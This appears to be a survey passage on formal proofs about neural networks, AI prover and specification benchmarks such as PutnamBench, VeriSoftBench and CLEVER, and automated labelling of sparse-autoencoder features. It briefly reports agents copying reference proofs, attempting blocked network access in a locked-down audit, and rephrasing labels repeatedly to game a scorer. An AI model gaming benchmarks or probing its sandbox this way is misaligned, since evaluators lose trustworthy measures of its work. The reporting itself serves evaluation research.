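The networks had a single layer with one attention head (one unit of the attention mechanism). Gross and colleagues examined one network and found that it used a simple method. The network gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by one, then copied whatever it attended to. The largest number therefore dominated the answer, and the order of the numbers hardly mattered. Measurements on all 151 networks, which had started training from different random weights, fitted this description.

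This structure allowed a much shorter proof. If a network answers correctly on certain related inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also correct on the original input. The proof therefore only has to cover combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it can use the worst possible order. This "cubic" proof took about 4 million times less arithmetic than checking every input and still guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95.3%.

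| Proof | Approximate arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average of 151 networks) |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, with a better way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without it | 2 million | 34.9% |

The proofs in the last two rows take about the same amount of computation but give very different guarantees. To save time, a sub-cubic proof finds the worst case of two parts of the network separately and adds them. This can combine cases that never occur together. Suppose one part contributes y and the other −y, where y is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but their separate worst cases are 0 and −10, which add to −10. Gross and colleagues knew which parts of the network varied with which tokens, so they could regroup the terms and avoid much of this underestimate.

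The researchers tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees and required more understanding of the network. Among some proofs of equal length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the researchers' simplified description more closely. In the clearest case, closeness of fit accounted for about 41% of the variation in the strength of the guarantee between networks. This suggests that faithful explanations make better proofs, but the evidence comes from one toy task.

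### Why the method has not reached large models

No description of a network is exact. In these small transformers, the simple description missed a tiny part of the attention calculation, which did almost no harm in practice. But anyone writing a proof has to assume that such errors combine in the worst possible way unless they can show otherwise. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the network's matrices (tables of weights) separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless.

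The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), a follow-up to this work, gives a formula for how the worst case grows from layer to layer. Let E_l be the limit on the error after layer l, K the most by which a layer can magnify a difference in its input, and e the new error that each layer's description adds. Then:

E_l = K × E_(l−1) + e

Suppose e is 0.01, K is 2 and the first layer starts with no error. After 12 layers, the limit on the error is about 41. If the errors simply added up, the limit would be 0.12. The real error may be even smaller, but using that in a proof requires a justification.

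Researchers also had to design each earlier proof by hand. The follow-up describes how to build a proof from a crosscoder instead. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder but finds features across many layers at once. A program can train one on any network, so in principle the procedure would work without a person studying each model. In tests on a small model that writes children's stories, the guarantees were informative within a single layer of one type but still not for the whole model.

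The proof failed, but the attempt was useful for interpretability because it showed where the crosscoder's description was inaccurate. Much of the error came from several features acting on the same neuron at once. When the researchers trained crosscoders to avoid this, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the full crosscoder's performance in one layer, up from 10%.

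### Proving that an explanation fits the network

Proofs can also test interpretability tools. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, first showed that the features these tools report can change when the meaning of a sentence barely does. They replaced one word with a synonym and checked how many of the 20 most active features stayed the same. For a sparse autoencoder on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the measured overlap corresponds to about 11 features. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, fewer than five stayed the same. A safety monitor that relied on those features could miss a dangerous request because of its wording.

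Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym replacements. To separate the two causes, Ladner and Althoff enclosed the activations for many rewordings in a continuous region and used a program to prove an upper limit on how far the autoencoder's reconstruction could be from the real activations anywhere in that region. The limit was fairly small in early layers and much larger in later ones. Direct searches for bad cases also found larger errors in later layers, so loose limits alone do not explain the difference.

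Retraining the autoencoder with this limit as part of its objective reduced the proved error by about 90% in the layer they tested. Even then, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to survive a rewording. They checked each layer separately. Joining the results into a proof for all of GPT-2 requires the region leaving each layer to fit inside the region checked for the next, but the checked regions were too small (by a factor of five in one example).

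### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work by Gross and colleagues, concluded from it that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC argues that it is often too hard to prove that something has no hidden pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but that is a sensible estimate until someone finds a reason to doubt it. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way, by assuming that the unexplained parts of a network behave like random noise unless there is evidence of structure. On the task of finding the largest of several numbers, this method gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did.

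Unlike a proved limit, such an estimate can be wrong, so ARC needs another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. It proposes counting the coincidences that an explanation leaves unexplained. In its example, a circuit of logic gates with eight inputs always outputs "true". Without an explanation, that is 256 coincidences, one for each combination of inputs, or 256 bits of surprise. Stating that the bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half takes 23 bits and leaves nothing unexplained. A program searching for explanations could score each one by adding its length in bits to the surprise that remains, though ARC has yet to show that this works on a large trained network.

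The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) clearest success so far is on networks with random weights. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that estimates a network's average output from its weights, without running it. The method beats the usual approach of running the network on many random inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes reached the same accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate the probability of some events too rare to show up in a sample that takes similar computation, which is important for safety. But the method relies on the weights being random and ignores the structure that training creates.

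Extending it to trained networks may well fail. Paul Christiano, who recently returned to lead ARC, writes in *Returning to ARC* that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. He gives less than even odds to the riskier of ARC's two main assumptions, that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than training the network. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible.

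### Whether these proofs depend on interpretability

Some proofs about networks need no interpretability. Standard verification programs can prove that small changes to one input won't change a network's answer, using only its weights and architecture. Proofs depend on interpretability when they have to cover all of a network's inputs and there are too many to check. Gross and colleagues could shorten their proofs only where they understood the network, and the parts they couldn't shorten seemed to be those they didn't understand. There may be other ways to get such proofs, but none of this work demonstrates one for a large model.

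The understanding that a proof relies on doesn't have to be readable by people. In *Competing with sampling*, ARC accepts that its explanations might be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, provided that an algorithm can use them. Feature labels written for human readers may therefore help little with proofs, while a precise account of how components interact could help a lot. Another option is to extract the network's method as ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a program that extracted Python code from a network that adds numbers. The researchers then proved the code correct for all numbers. That theorem is about the extracted code, so it makes a system safer only if the code replaces the network or someone shows that the two always agree.

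Some specifications may also depend on interpretability. Dalrymple and colleagues consider requiring that an AI never give advice it believes to be harmful. This avoids having to predict every consequence of the advice, but it requires a reliable way to read beliefs from a network's activations.

For trained networks, formal proof and interpretability research help each other, and faster proof writing is worth less than it is for software. Ladner and Althoff already used AI to write code, run experiments and put their proofs into Lean. They could not verify a whole model because the bounds they could prove were too loose, and better descriptions of the network are one of the few known ways to tighten such bounds. Proofs can also give interpretability a check that a wrong explanation is unlikely to pass. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how to grade an explanation by the strength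 of the guarantee it supports and the length of the proof. An AI could propose thousands of explanations to grade this way, but for now nearly all explanations of a large model would get the same useless score.

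## Benchmark tests of AI at writing specifications and proofs

Many theorems about ordinary software are worth proving, and until recently the main obstacle was the labour of proving them. Benchmarks suggest that AI can now do much of that labour. On the best-known proof benchmark, AI systems solved almost nothing in 2024 and every problem in August 2026. Specification writing has fewer benchmarks, and they are harder to score. In the most thorough one, about half of the human-written reference answers were wrong.

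### How an AI prover works

A proof task usually starts with a theorem that a person has stated in Lean and a gap where the proof should go. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, built a simple prover to find out which parts of such systems matter. A language model writes a complete proof, and Lean tries to compile it. If that fails, Lean returns error messages and what remains to be proved. The model updates a short set of notes on what it has learned, then writes a new version. It can also search Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, for theorems to reuse. Once a proof compiles, a second model checks that the prover hasn't changed the theorem.

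Requena and colleagues tested these parts on 100 competition problems with Claude Opus 4.5. Letting the model read the errors and repair its proof helped most. Keeping notes gave the second-largest gain, and searching the library added a little more. Fifty fresh attempts without feedback helped mainly on the easier problems.

Some arithmetic shows why repair works so much better than starting again. Suppose a proof has m steps and the model gets each one right with probability r. A single attempt succeeds with probability r^m. If the model can keep the correct steps and retry only the wrong ones, the probability of success after n rounds is:

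P = (1 − (1 − r)^n)^m

If a proof has 20 steps and each is correct with probability r = 0.8, a single attempt succeeds 1.2% of the time. Three separate attempts raise that to 3.4%, while three rounds of repair raise it to 85%. Real proofs gain less from repair because the whole plan is sometimes wrong, and then fixing individual lines doesn't help.

A prover can split a harder theorem into lemmas, smaller theorems that together imply the main one. Hilbert, a prover from 2025, first writes a proof sketch that assumes the lemmas and has Lean check that the theorem follows from them. It then tries to prove each lemma separately and splits any that are still too hard. If it fails to prove one lemma, it can keep its proofs of the others.

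Developers can also train a model on the proofs that Lean accepts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 learns from successful proofs of lemmas, and in some other systems one model invents theorems that another can only just prove. Lean's kernel rarely accepts a wrong proof, so the training data contains almost none. This specialised training has become less important, however. Requena and colleagues used an ordinary commercial model and did better than many more complex systems.

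### Competition mathematics

*PutnamBench* (Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 672 problems from the Putnam, a North American university mathematics competition, translated into Lean by hand. The median contestant typically scores zero out of 120. One of the easiest problems is to prove that any product ab, with a and b at least 2, can be written as xy + xz + yz + 1 for positive whole numbers x, y and z. The key step is choosing x = a − 1, y = b − 1 and z = 1, after which Lean's built-in procedures can do the algebra. GPT-4o found this proof but solved no other Lean problem in ten attempts at each. Together, all the methods tested in the paper solved less than 1% of the problems.

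The table shows some of the later results, mostly from a comparison in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026).

| System | Published | Problems solved (of 672) | Reported effort per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilbert | September 2025 | 462 | about 1,840 attempts |
| Ax-Prover | October 2025 | 91 | one attempt, about 100 tool calls |
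| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | 581 | 10 days on an H20 chip |
| Requena and colleagues' minimal agent | February 2026 | 365 | $12.60 |
| Goedel-Architect | June 2026 | 642 | $5.80 |
| Aleph Prover | August 2026 | 672 | $74 |
| Lwin's agent, with Claude Opus 5 | October 2026 | 672 | $4.72 |

The scores don't rise steadily, because the systems used very different amounts of time and money. The cost of a perfect score fell quickly after someone first reached it. Aleph Prover, a commercial system, spent up to $1,469 on a single problem. Lwin's agent took a median of 27 minutes per problem and cost about $3,200 for the whole benchmark. Lwin also lists a run with the model DeepSeek V4 that solved all 672 problems for an average of 17 cents each.

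These scores are less impressive than they look. About 60% of Putnam problems ask contestants to find an answer, such as a formula, and prove it, but this version of the benchmark includes the answer in the theorem. The problems have also been public for years, and Lwin could not rule out that the models had seen solutions in training.

AI systems are also solving many of the problems on harder benchmarks. On October 29, 2026, four models were tied at 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which Epoch AI describes as a set of graduate-level problems with Lean-checked proofs. One of the four, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took under six minutes and cost 56 cents per problem. The *Lean AI formalization leaderboard* from lean-eval uses problems that its organisers hoped would mostly be out of reach of public models at launch, such as the existence of Milnor's exotic 7-sphere, a landmark result in topology.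 The leading system, Axiom Prover, has solved 264 of them.

### Proofs about programs

Success in mathematics might not carry over to software. Mathematical proofs can rely on Mathlib, which appears many times in models' training data, whereas a software project has its own definitions, which a prover has to learn while working on the proof. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 500 theorems from 23 real Lean projects, including compilers, type systems and cryptographic circuits. A model may have to follow a chain of definitions through several files to prove one of these theorems.

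In February 2026 the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, proved 41% of the theorems when given only the definitions and lemmas it needed, and 35% when given as much of the project as it could read. Each model had eight attempts at a theorem, with up to three repairs per attempt. Goedel-Prover-V2, a model specially trained on mathematics, proved less than 6%, so skill at mathematical proof did not transfer well. Even with exactly the right context, the models failed most of the time, which means finding the relevant definitions was only part of the difficulty.

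Most scores since then come from a subset of 100 theorems that Xin and colleagues prepared for Aristotle, a specialised prover. Aristotle proved 69 of them and Gemini 3 Pro proved 65. By October, Lwin had found that Claude Opus 5 could prove all 100 in Claude Code, a general coding agent that lets a model edit files and run commands, without special tools for Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol, on a low-effort setting, proved 93 in a similar agent. With Lwin's search tools and reviewer, it proved all 100 for a total of $62.

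Gemini scored 65% on the subset and 35% on the full benchmark, which suggests that the subset is easier. One reason is that the prover can see every earlier lemma in the same file, including those the human proof used. Lwin did not test the other 400 theorems, so the result does not show that AI has solved VeriSoftBench. Still, a rise from 69% to 100% on the same theorems in eight months is very fast.

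Two other benchmarks, Verina and VeriBench, focus on smaller programs. Each of Verina's 189 tasks comes with a specification, and the AI has to write a Lean program and prove that it meets the specification. Each of the 884 tasks in the full VeriBench release starts with a Python program, and the AI has to write a Lean version, a specification and the proofs. VeriBench's score combines all the stages, so a weakness in one lowers the total.

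Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, used Verina and VeriBench to compare passing tests with having a proof. They point out that if a bug affects 1 input in 10,000, a program has a 90% chance of passing 1,000 random tests (0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905). In their experiment, a model wrote a program, then had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and 50 more to prove it wrong, with Lean's error messages after each attempt. On Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 15% of its programs correct and GPT-5.1 proved 19%. On an earlier VeriBench set of 153 tasks, each model proved only one program correct. More than half of the Verina programs passed every test but had neither a proof nor a counterexample.

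These low scores probably reflect the test procedure more than the models. The procedure used fixed prompts and limited each reply to 4,096 tokens, perhaps 3,000 words. Logical Intelligence (2026), which makes Aleph Prover, announced a perfect score on Verina in a May 2026 press release and said that the benchmark's authors had confirmed it. Claude Opus 4.6 itself did far better on another benchmark, CLEVER, when it ran inside Claude Code. There it proved programs correct for about 90% of the sound specifications. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits Requena and colleagues' finding that the loop around a model matters a great deal.

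In Lwin's largest example, GPT-6 Astra completed a proof about the calculus of constructions, a formal logic. The proof is 28,600 lines of Lean in 233 files. The model needed an operator to restart it from checkpoints and give it strategic guidance. Lwin therefore doesn't report a time or cost, and nobody can calculate a speed-up from this example.

### What a passing proof leaves to check

A benchmark can be untrustworthy even if its kernel almost never accepts an invalid proof. An agent may try to raise its score by changing what it is proving, for instance by altering a definition or adding a convenient assumption, or by exploiting a flaw in the surrounding software. Evaluators therefore compare the submitted theorem with a trusted copy, list every assumption the proof uses and, where possible, check the proof with a second, independently written kernel.

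These checks affect the scores. On the 100 VeriSoftBench theorems, Lwin's agent with Claude Opus 5 produced 96 proofs that used only standard assumptions, and most other configurations produced fewer than 90. The nonstandard assumptions came from the projects, not from cheating by the agents. Some of the projects' lemmas had unfinished proofs or relied on trusting compiled code, and the agents' proofs used those lemmas.

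No kernel can detect that an agent has copied a valid proof. In some early runs, Lwin's agents found the benchmark's reference proofs and submitted near-copies of them. Lwin later audited 86 tasks in a locked-down environment and found that agents had tried to contact public code-hosting sites during 26 of them, but the environment blocked every request. Copying makes a benchmark score misleading, but it would do no harm in a real project, where a valid proof is useful wherever it came from.

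### Writing the specification

CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 small programming problems, tests specification writing directly. The AI sees an English description of a function and writes a formal specification for it. It doesn't see the reference specification, which a person has written. To pass, it then has to prove in Lean that the two specifications are equivalent. If P is the AI's specification and Q is the reference, the theorem is:

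for every program f: (f satisfies P on all inputs) ↔ (f satisfies Q on all inputs)

The AI also has to write a program and prove that it satisfies the reference. This design replaces a judge's opinion with a proof. Scores in the original 2025 tests were very low, and no model on the CLEVER leaderboard solves more than 1 of the 161 problems from start to finish.

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with three coding agents. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, did best, but its specifications passed CLEVER's check for only 67 of the problems. The researchers found that errors in the benchmark caused most of the failures. Of the 161 reference specifications, 80 were arguably wrong. The researchers sent each finding to CLEVER's creators, who accepted all of them.

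| Result | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguably valid specification in at least one run (161 problems) | 98.8% | 93.2% | 87.0% |
| Specification that CLEVER accepted in at least one run (161 problems) | 41.6% | 37.3% | 28.6% |
| Program proved correct against a sound reference (78 problems) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 67.9% |
| Program proved correct against the AI's own valid specification (157 problems) | 96.2% | 90.4% | 75.2% |

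The most common slip in the references' Lean code, found in 15 of them, was writing "and" where the author meant "if". Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, provided the list isn't empty. The correct specification is "if the list is not empty, the output is its largest number". If the author writes "the list is not empty, and the output is its largest number", the specification is false whenever the list is empty, so no program can satisfy it. Misplaced brackets were also frequent. Misreadings of the English description were more common than either slip, with 21 cases.

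In 13 more problems the reference was sound, but the AI had interpreted the description differently. For example, "Return the largest number in a list" doesn't specify what to return for an empty list. One specification might require 0 and another might allow any answer. The two aren't equivalent, so CLEVER would reject one of them. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to write out all the reasonable readings of the problems it hadn't yet matched. Only 15 of the 290 specifications it produced matched the reference, so more attempts don't help much when the description is ambiguous.

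The equivalence test can also accept specifications that it should reject. If no program can satisfy either P or Q, both sides of the theorem are false for every f, so the theorem is true. Claude passed two problems this way. Sosso and colleagues suggest also asking, for each specification, for a program that provably meets it, which would rule this out.

They conclude that CLEVER no longer separates the best systems. On the problems with sound references, Claude and GPT-5.4 are only two proofs apart, and much of the remaining difficulty comes from mistakes and ambiguity in the benchmark. They recommend harder tasks that involve several functions or whole projects, with unambiguous descriptions.

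The 98.8% figure counts a problem if Claude wrote a valid specification in any of up to three runs. In single runs over all the problems, the share was 91.3% with a simple prompt and 97.5% with detailed guidance. A specification counted as valid if Claude, which had written it, found no error in it while attempting the equivalence proof. The researchers inspected these judgements and considered them reliable, but CLEVER's developers confirmed only the faults in the benchmark. The problems are also much easier to specify than most real software, because they are adapted from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises.

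Even so, human experts wrote flawed specifications for about half of these simple functions, while Claude found a fault in its own specification for only 10 problems with the simple prompt and 2 with guidance. The human mistakes were mostly slips in Lean, which AI seems good at avoiding and finding. PutnamBench had similar errors on a smaller scale. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* (2026) reports that Aleph Prover found 28 formal statements that did not match the English originals, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections.

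Proving a program correct is a weaker way to find such mistakes. When Claude tried to prove programs correct against CLEVER's flawed references, it said the reference was at fault in about half the cases. In 34 others, it proved a program correct against an incorrect specification.

### A true theorem about a useless program

A sorting function shows how this can happen. Suppose someone wants a program that puts a list of numbers in ascending order and writes the specification "the output is sorted". The following program meets it:

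```lean
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_sorted (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program ignores its input and always returns an empty list. The theorem is that each number in the output is at most as large as every later one. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so the theorem is true, and Lean accepts the proof.

The obvious repair is to require the output to have the same length as the input, but then a program could return a list of zeros. The author might add that input and output must contain the same values. The input [3, 1, 3] could still produce [1, 1, 3], which is sorted, has the right length and contains only the values 1 and 3. The condition that works is that the output is a rearrangement of the input, so that every value appears equally often in both:

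```lean
(sort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort xs).Perm xs
```

For any list of numbers, exactly one output satisfies these two conditions. An AI could probably have found the missing condition on its own by searching for obviously wrong programs that satisfy each draft of the specification.

Other questions depend on what the program is for. If the list contains hospital patients and the program sorts them by urgency, the specification has to say whether equally urgent patients stay in order of arrival and where a patient with no urgency score should go. The specification also doesn't mention speed. A program that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one would satisfy it, but 20 items have about 2.4 × 10^18 orders. An AI can list such questions and suggest answers, but the people who run the hospital have to choose.

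### Whether specification is now the bottleneck

Kleppmann predicted that the difficulty would move from proofs to specifications. This looks right for small programs and clearly stated mathematics, but is less certain for large systems. Amrollahi and colleagues found that proof was still the main obstacle for the models and procedure they tested. Better agents have since beaten those results on small functions, but the guidance that GPT-6 Astra needed for its 233-file proof suggests that long proofs can still take up people's time.

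Sosso and colleagues' results suggest that AI can write specifications as well, so specification may not be a bottleneck either, but only when someone has already described what the program should do. CLEVER supplies a short description of one function with simple inputs and outputs. Most working software has no such description, and its behaviour depends on files, databases, other programs and hardware.

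Amrollahi and colleagues tried to address this gap using six bugs from SWE-Bench, a benchmark built from repairs to real software. For each bug, they wrote a Lean specification by hand that could distinguish the faulty code from the repaired code, which the project's own tests could not do. This is good evidence that specifications can catch bugs in production code. But the researchers already knew what the bugs were, which makes it much easier to decide what to specify.

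Another of their examples shows how much can depend on the model of the system. For nearly a decade, Java's binary search calculated the midpoint between two positions as (lo + hi) / 2. On very large lists, lo + hi exceeded the largest whole number that the program could store, and the search failed. Amrollahi and colleagues present this as a bug that a specification would catch, which is true if the specification models fixed-size numbers. The faulty formula is correct for Lean's natural numbers, which have no upper limit, so an AI could prove it correct. Similarly, a proof about a database log can miss data loss in a power cut unless the model includes a crash between two writes.

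The overall speed-up depends heavily on how much of this work AI can take over. In the illustrative 100-day formal project, faster proof writing alone gave a speed-up of 4.8. Suppose 10 of the 20 days not spent on proofs go to writing specifications. If AI makes that work 10 times faster too, the project takes 11.8 days, a speed-up of 8.5. If people then need 5 extra days to review specifications they didn't write, the speed-up falls to 6.0.

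Reviewing specifications may be the harder part to speed up. Lwin warns that proving that a system meets an inadequate specification can create unwarranted confidence in an unsafe system, and recommends that people review the specifications. VeriBench uses an AI judge, which people have audited, to estimate whether a set of theorems covers what the reference requires. Such a judge can save time, but unlike the kernel that checks proofs, it sometimes accepts wrong answers.

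This review is demanding but manageable for software that confines an AI system, because engineers can say in ordinary language which actions the software must block. It is much harder for a property such as honesty. CLEVER could show that half of its references were wrong because each came with a description and examples to compare it with, but people have not yet agreed on a description of honesty that could be used in the same way.

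## Experiments in labelling neurons and features with AI

Feature labelling is the part of interpretability most like proof writing, because a program can partly check the results. Language models have already labelled millions of features for a small fraction of a cent each, but the quality of the labels is much less clear. The usual scores test whether another language model can use a label to predict the feature's activations, and a label can pass that test without describing what the feature does in the network.

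### GPT-4 and the neurons of GPT-2

Most later work builds on a method from OpenAI. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. They ran about 60,000 short excerpts through GPT-2 XL and recorded how strongly each neuron activated on each token (a word or part of a word). For each neuron, GPT-4 then read the five excerpts that activated it most strongly and wrote a short label.

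To test the label, the researchers gave GPT-4 the label and some text, but not the activations, and had it predict how strongly the neuron would activate on each token. If the label was "words about weather", for example, GPT-4 should predict a high activation on "rain" and almost none on "the". The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions were useless.

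Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had labels that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI acknowledged that most of these neurons were not very interesting, that the vast majority of labels scored poorly, and that people still wrote better labels. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* gives the example of one layer where the average score was 0.147.

Even the best labels were unreliable. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 had rated as best explained. These neurons activated only 64% of the time when their labels implied they would, and the labels accounted for only half of the activations. The paper also found no evidence that GPT-2 XL used these neurons to process the concepts in the labels.

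Part of the trouble was that single neurons are poor units to label. Sparse autoencoders gave researchers better ones, but far more of them.

### Delphi and cheaper scores

In 2024, EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, released a free library for labelling sparse-autoencoder features, which later became Delphi. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a version of it in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The open model Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 short passages with the activating tokens marked, then writes a label. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

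Scoring used to be the expensive part because GPT-4 had to predict an activation for every token. Delphi mainly uses two simpler tests. In detection, a language model reads the label and picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model reads passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature. EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million features would cost $1,300 with Llama, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

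A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers "bus stop", while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses "won't stop". Random passages seldom contain "stop", so the broad label could score very well on them. The test needs passages that nearly fit the feature, such as ones with "bus stop", to expose the mistake, and EleutherAI acknowledged that its random passages were a weak test of this.

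Fuzzing and detection are cheaper to run than the original scoring method and agree with human ratings about as well. When Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate 81 labels, the rank correlation with those ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.59 for detection and 0.60 for the original method. By these measures, AI had also caught up with people at writing labels. In EleutherAI's 2024 tests, labels from Llama, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human researcher scored similarly, although the human comparison covered only 35 features.

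However, a label can be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders trained on a family of language models with ones trained on copies of those models with randomised weights. In many settings, especially with larger models, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models.

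This is probably because features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens. A label such as "the word 'table'" can predict such a feature perfectly. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but the label scores didn't reflect this. When Heap and colleagues scrambled the input so that a token no longer had a consistent representation, scores fell to about chance. The scores therefore measure whether a label predicts activations, but a high score doesn't show that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

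### Agents that test rival labels

A label based on a fixed set of passages may describe only what those passages happen to share. An agent can check this by writing new text and measuring whether the feature activates. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that starts with four rival labels, tests each on new sentences, and then accepts, rejects or revises it.

One feature shows the advantage of testing inputs. Neuronpedia, a public website of automatically labelled features, described it as responding to English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and concluded that it responded only to "can't".

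Han and colleagues compared the agent with Neuronpedia's method on three language models, using GPT-5 to write the labels in both cases. The agent's labels were much better for writing new text that activated a feature. In the layer that improved most, the success rate rose from 12% to 67%. The labels were only slightly better for predicting activations in existing text, where accuracy rose from 52% to 68% in that layer and didn't change in another. This makes sense, because a rough idea of the topic is often enough to pick out the right passage, but writing a new passage requires knowing exactly what triggers the feature. Each of these figures comes from only ten features.

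Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, report a similar system that revises a one-shot label up to four times. They ranked the labels on seven measures, and a revised label came first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 64% with GPT-4o mini.

These results are weaker than they seem, because the original label was compared with four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would come first 80% of the time, which is about what happened with Gemini and Claude. With GPT-4o mini, the original label came first 37% of the time, nearly twice the 20% expected by chance, so the typical revision probably made the label worse.

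Individual cases are more convincing. One feature's original label was about knowledge and understanding of technology, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also used their system to find neurons that respond to particular kinds of Python code. They report that it cut the analysis from about one researcher-day to under two minutes, which is a speed-up of more than 240 times if the day is eight hours. But the system found only two of the four neurons that researchers had identified by hand, and its designers had given it the categories to look for, including single and double quotation marks. The researchers who worked by hand were working out a circuit, so they also had to discover what the neurons did together.

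### Why human experts scored worst

In *Automating interpretability with agents* (2026), Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked Delphi's labels for 50 features from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the input when the feature was about what the model would write next. Two were factually wrong, and three were unclear or too long.

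They built an agent using Claude Haiku 4.5 to fix these problems. It could write sentences designed to disprove its own label, score a draft label, and steer the model by strengthening or weakening a feature while the model writes. They then compared its labels for 27 features with Delphi's and with those of human interpretability researchers, who could also test prompts and steer the model.

| Measure | Delphi | Agent | Human experts |
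|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 85.1% | 80.9% | 58.0% |
| Fuzzing | 78.8% | 76.5% | 58.9% |
| Embedding score | 87.5% | 87.5% | 85.9% |
| Average of the three | 83.8% | 81.6% | 67.6% |
| Features with the best label (of 27) | 13 | 13 | 1 |

The embedding score measures whether a label is closer in meaning to passages that activate the feature than to passages that don't. Parkhamchuk and Payne's headline figures are 58% for humans, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi, but the human figure is for detection alone, while the other two are averages. The human average is 68%, which makes the gap smaller but still large.

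Parkhamchuk and Payne see this as weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling, and that the features themselves may set it. Many features have no neat one-sentence description, so even a perfect investigator could not write a high-scoring label for them. The scores support this explanation, since the best available label averaged 92% for features that responded mostly to a single token and 77% for those that responded to many.

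The poor human scores are hard to explain by bad features. If those were the main limit, the experts should have scored about as well as Delphi, but they scored 16 points lower. A feature that responds to many tokens also isn't necessarily bad, since an abstract concept such as sarcasm can be expressed in almost any words.

A fault in the scoring better explains the human results. Delphi labelled one feature "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human label added "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. People had tried to cover a feature's weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of all its activations and are much noisier than the strongest ones. Their labels were longer and had more qualifications, and Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have applied them badly. One human label scored about 30%, well below chance, although it had been accurate in manual tests. A stronger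 model might use such labels better, since Paulo and colleagues found that smaller scoring models gave lower scores.

The agent also adapted to the scoring. It rarely used steering, because describing a feature's effect on the output didn't improve its score. On one feature, it rephrased its label 45 times in a row to try to gain 2%. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent and Delphi. Because the scoring is noisy, however, keeping the highest of many scores favours labels that suit the scoring method.

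The scoring is therefore the more likely problem, but this conclusion depends on the researchers' own judgement that the human labels were better. Twenty-seven features from one layer of a small model are also too few to rule out poor features as a second cause.

### Testing what a feature does

A different score leaves more room for improvement. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, had a language model write new passages that should activate a feature according to its label, and similar passages that should not. Let A be the share of the first set that activates it and B the share of the second set that doesn't. The score is:

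input score = 2AB / (A + B)

An overly broad label with A = 0.95 and B = 0.5 scores 0.66. On 100 features from Gemma-2-2B, the paper's agent scored 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for SAGE. Claude Code reached 94.0% on 25 features when it had no spending limit, but it used 13.3 million tokens per feature, about 18 times as many as the paper's agent.

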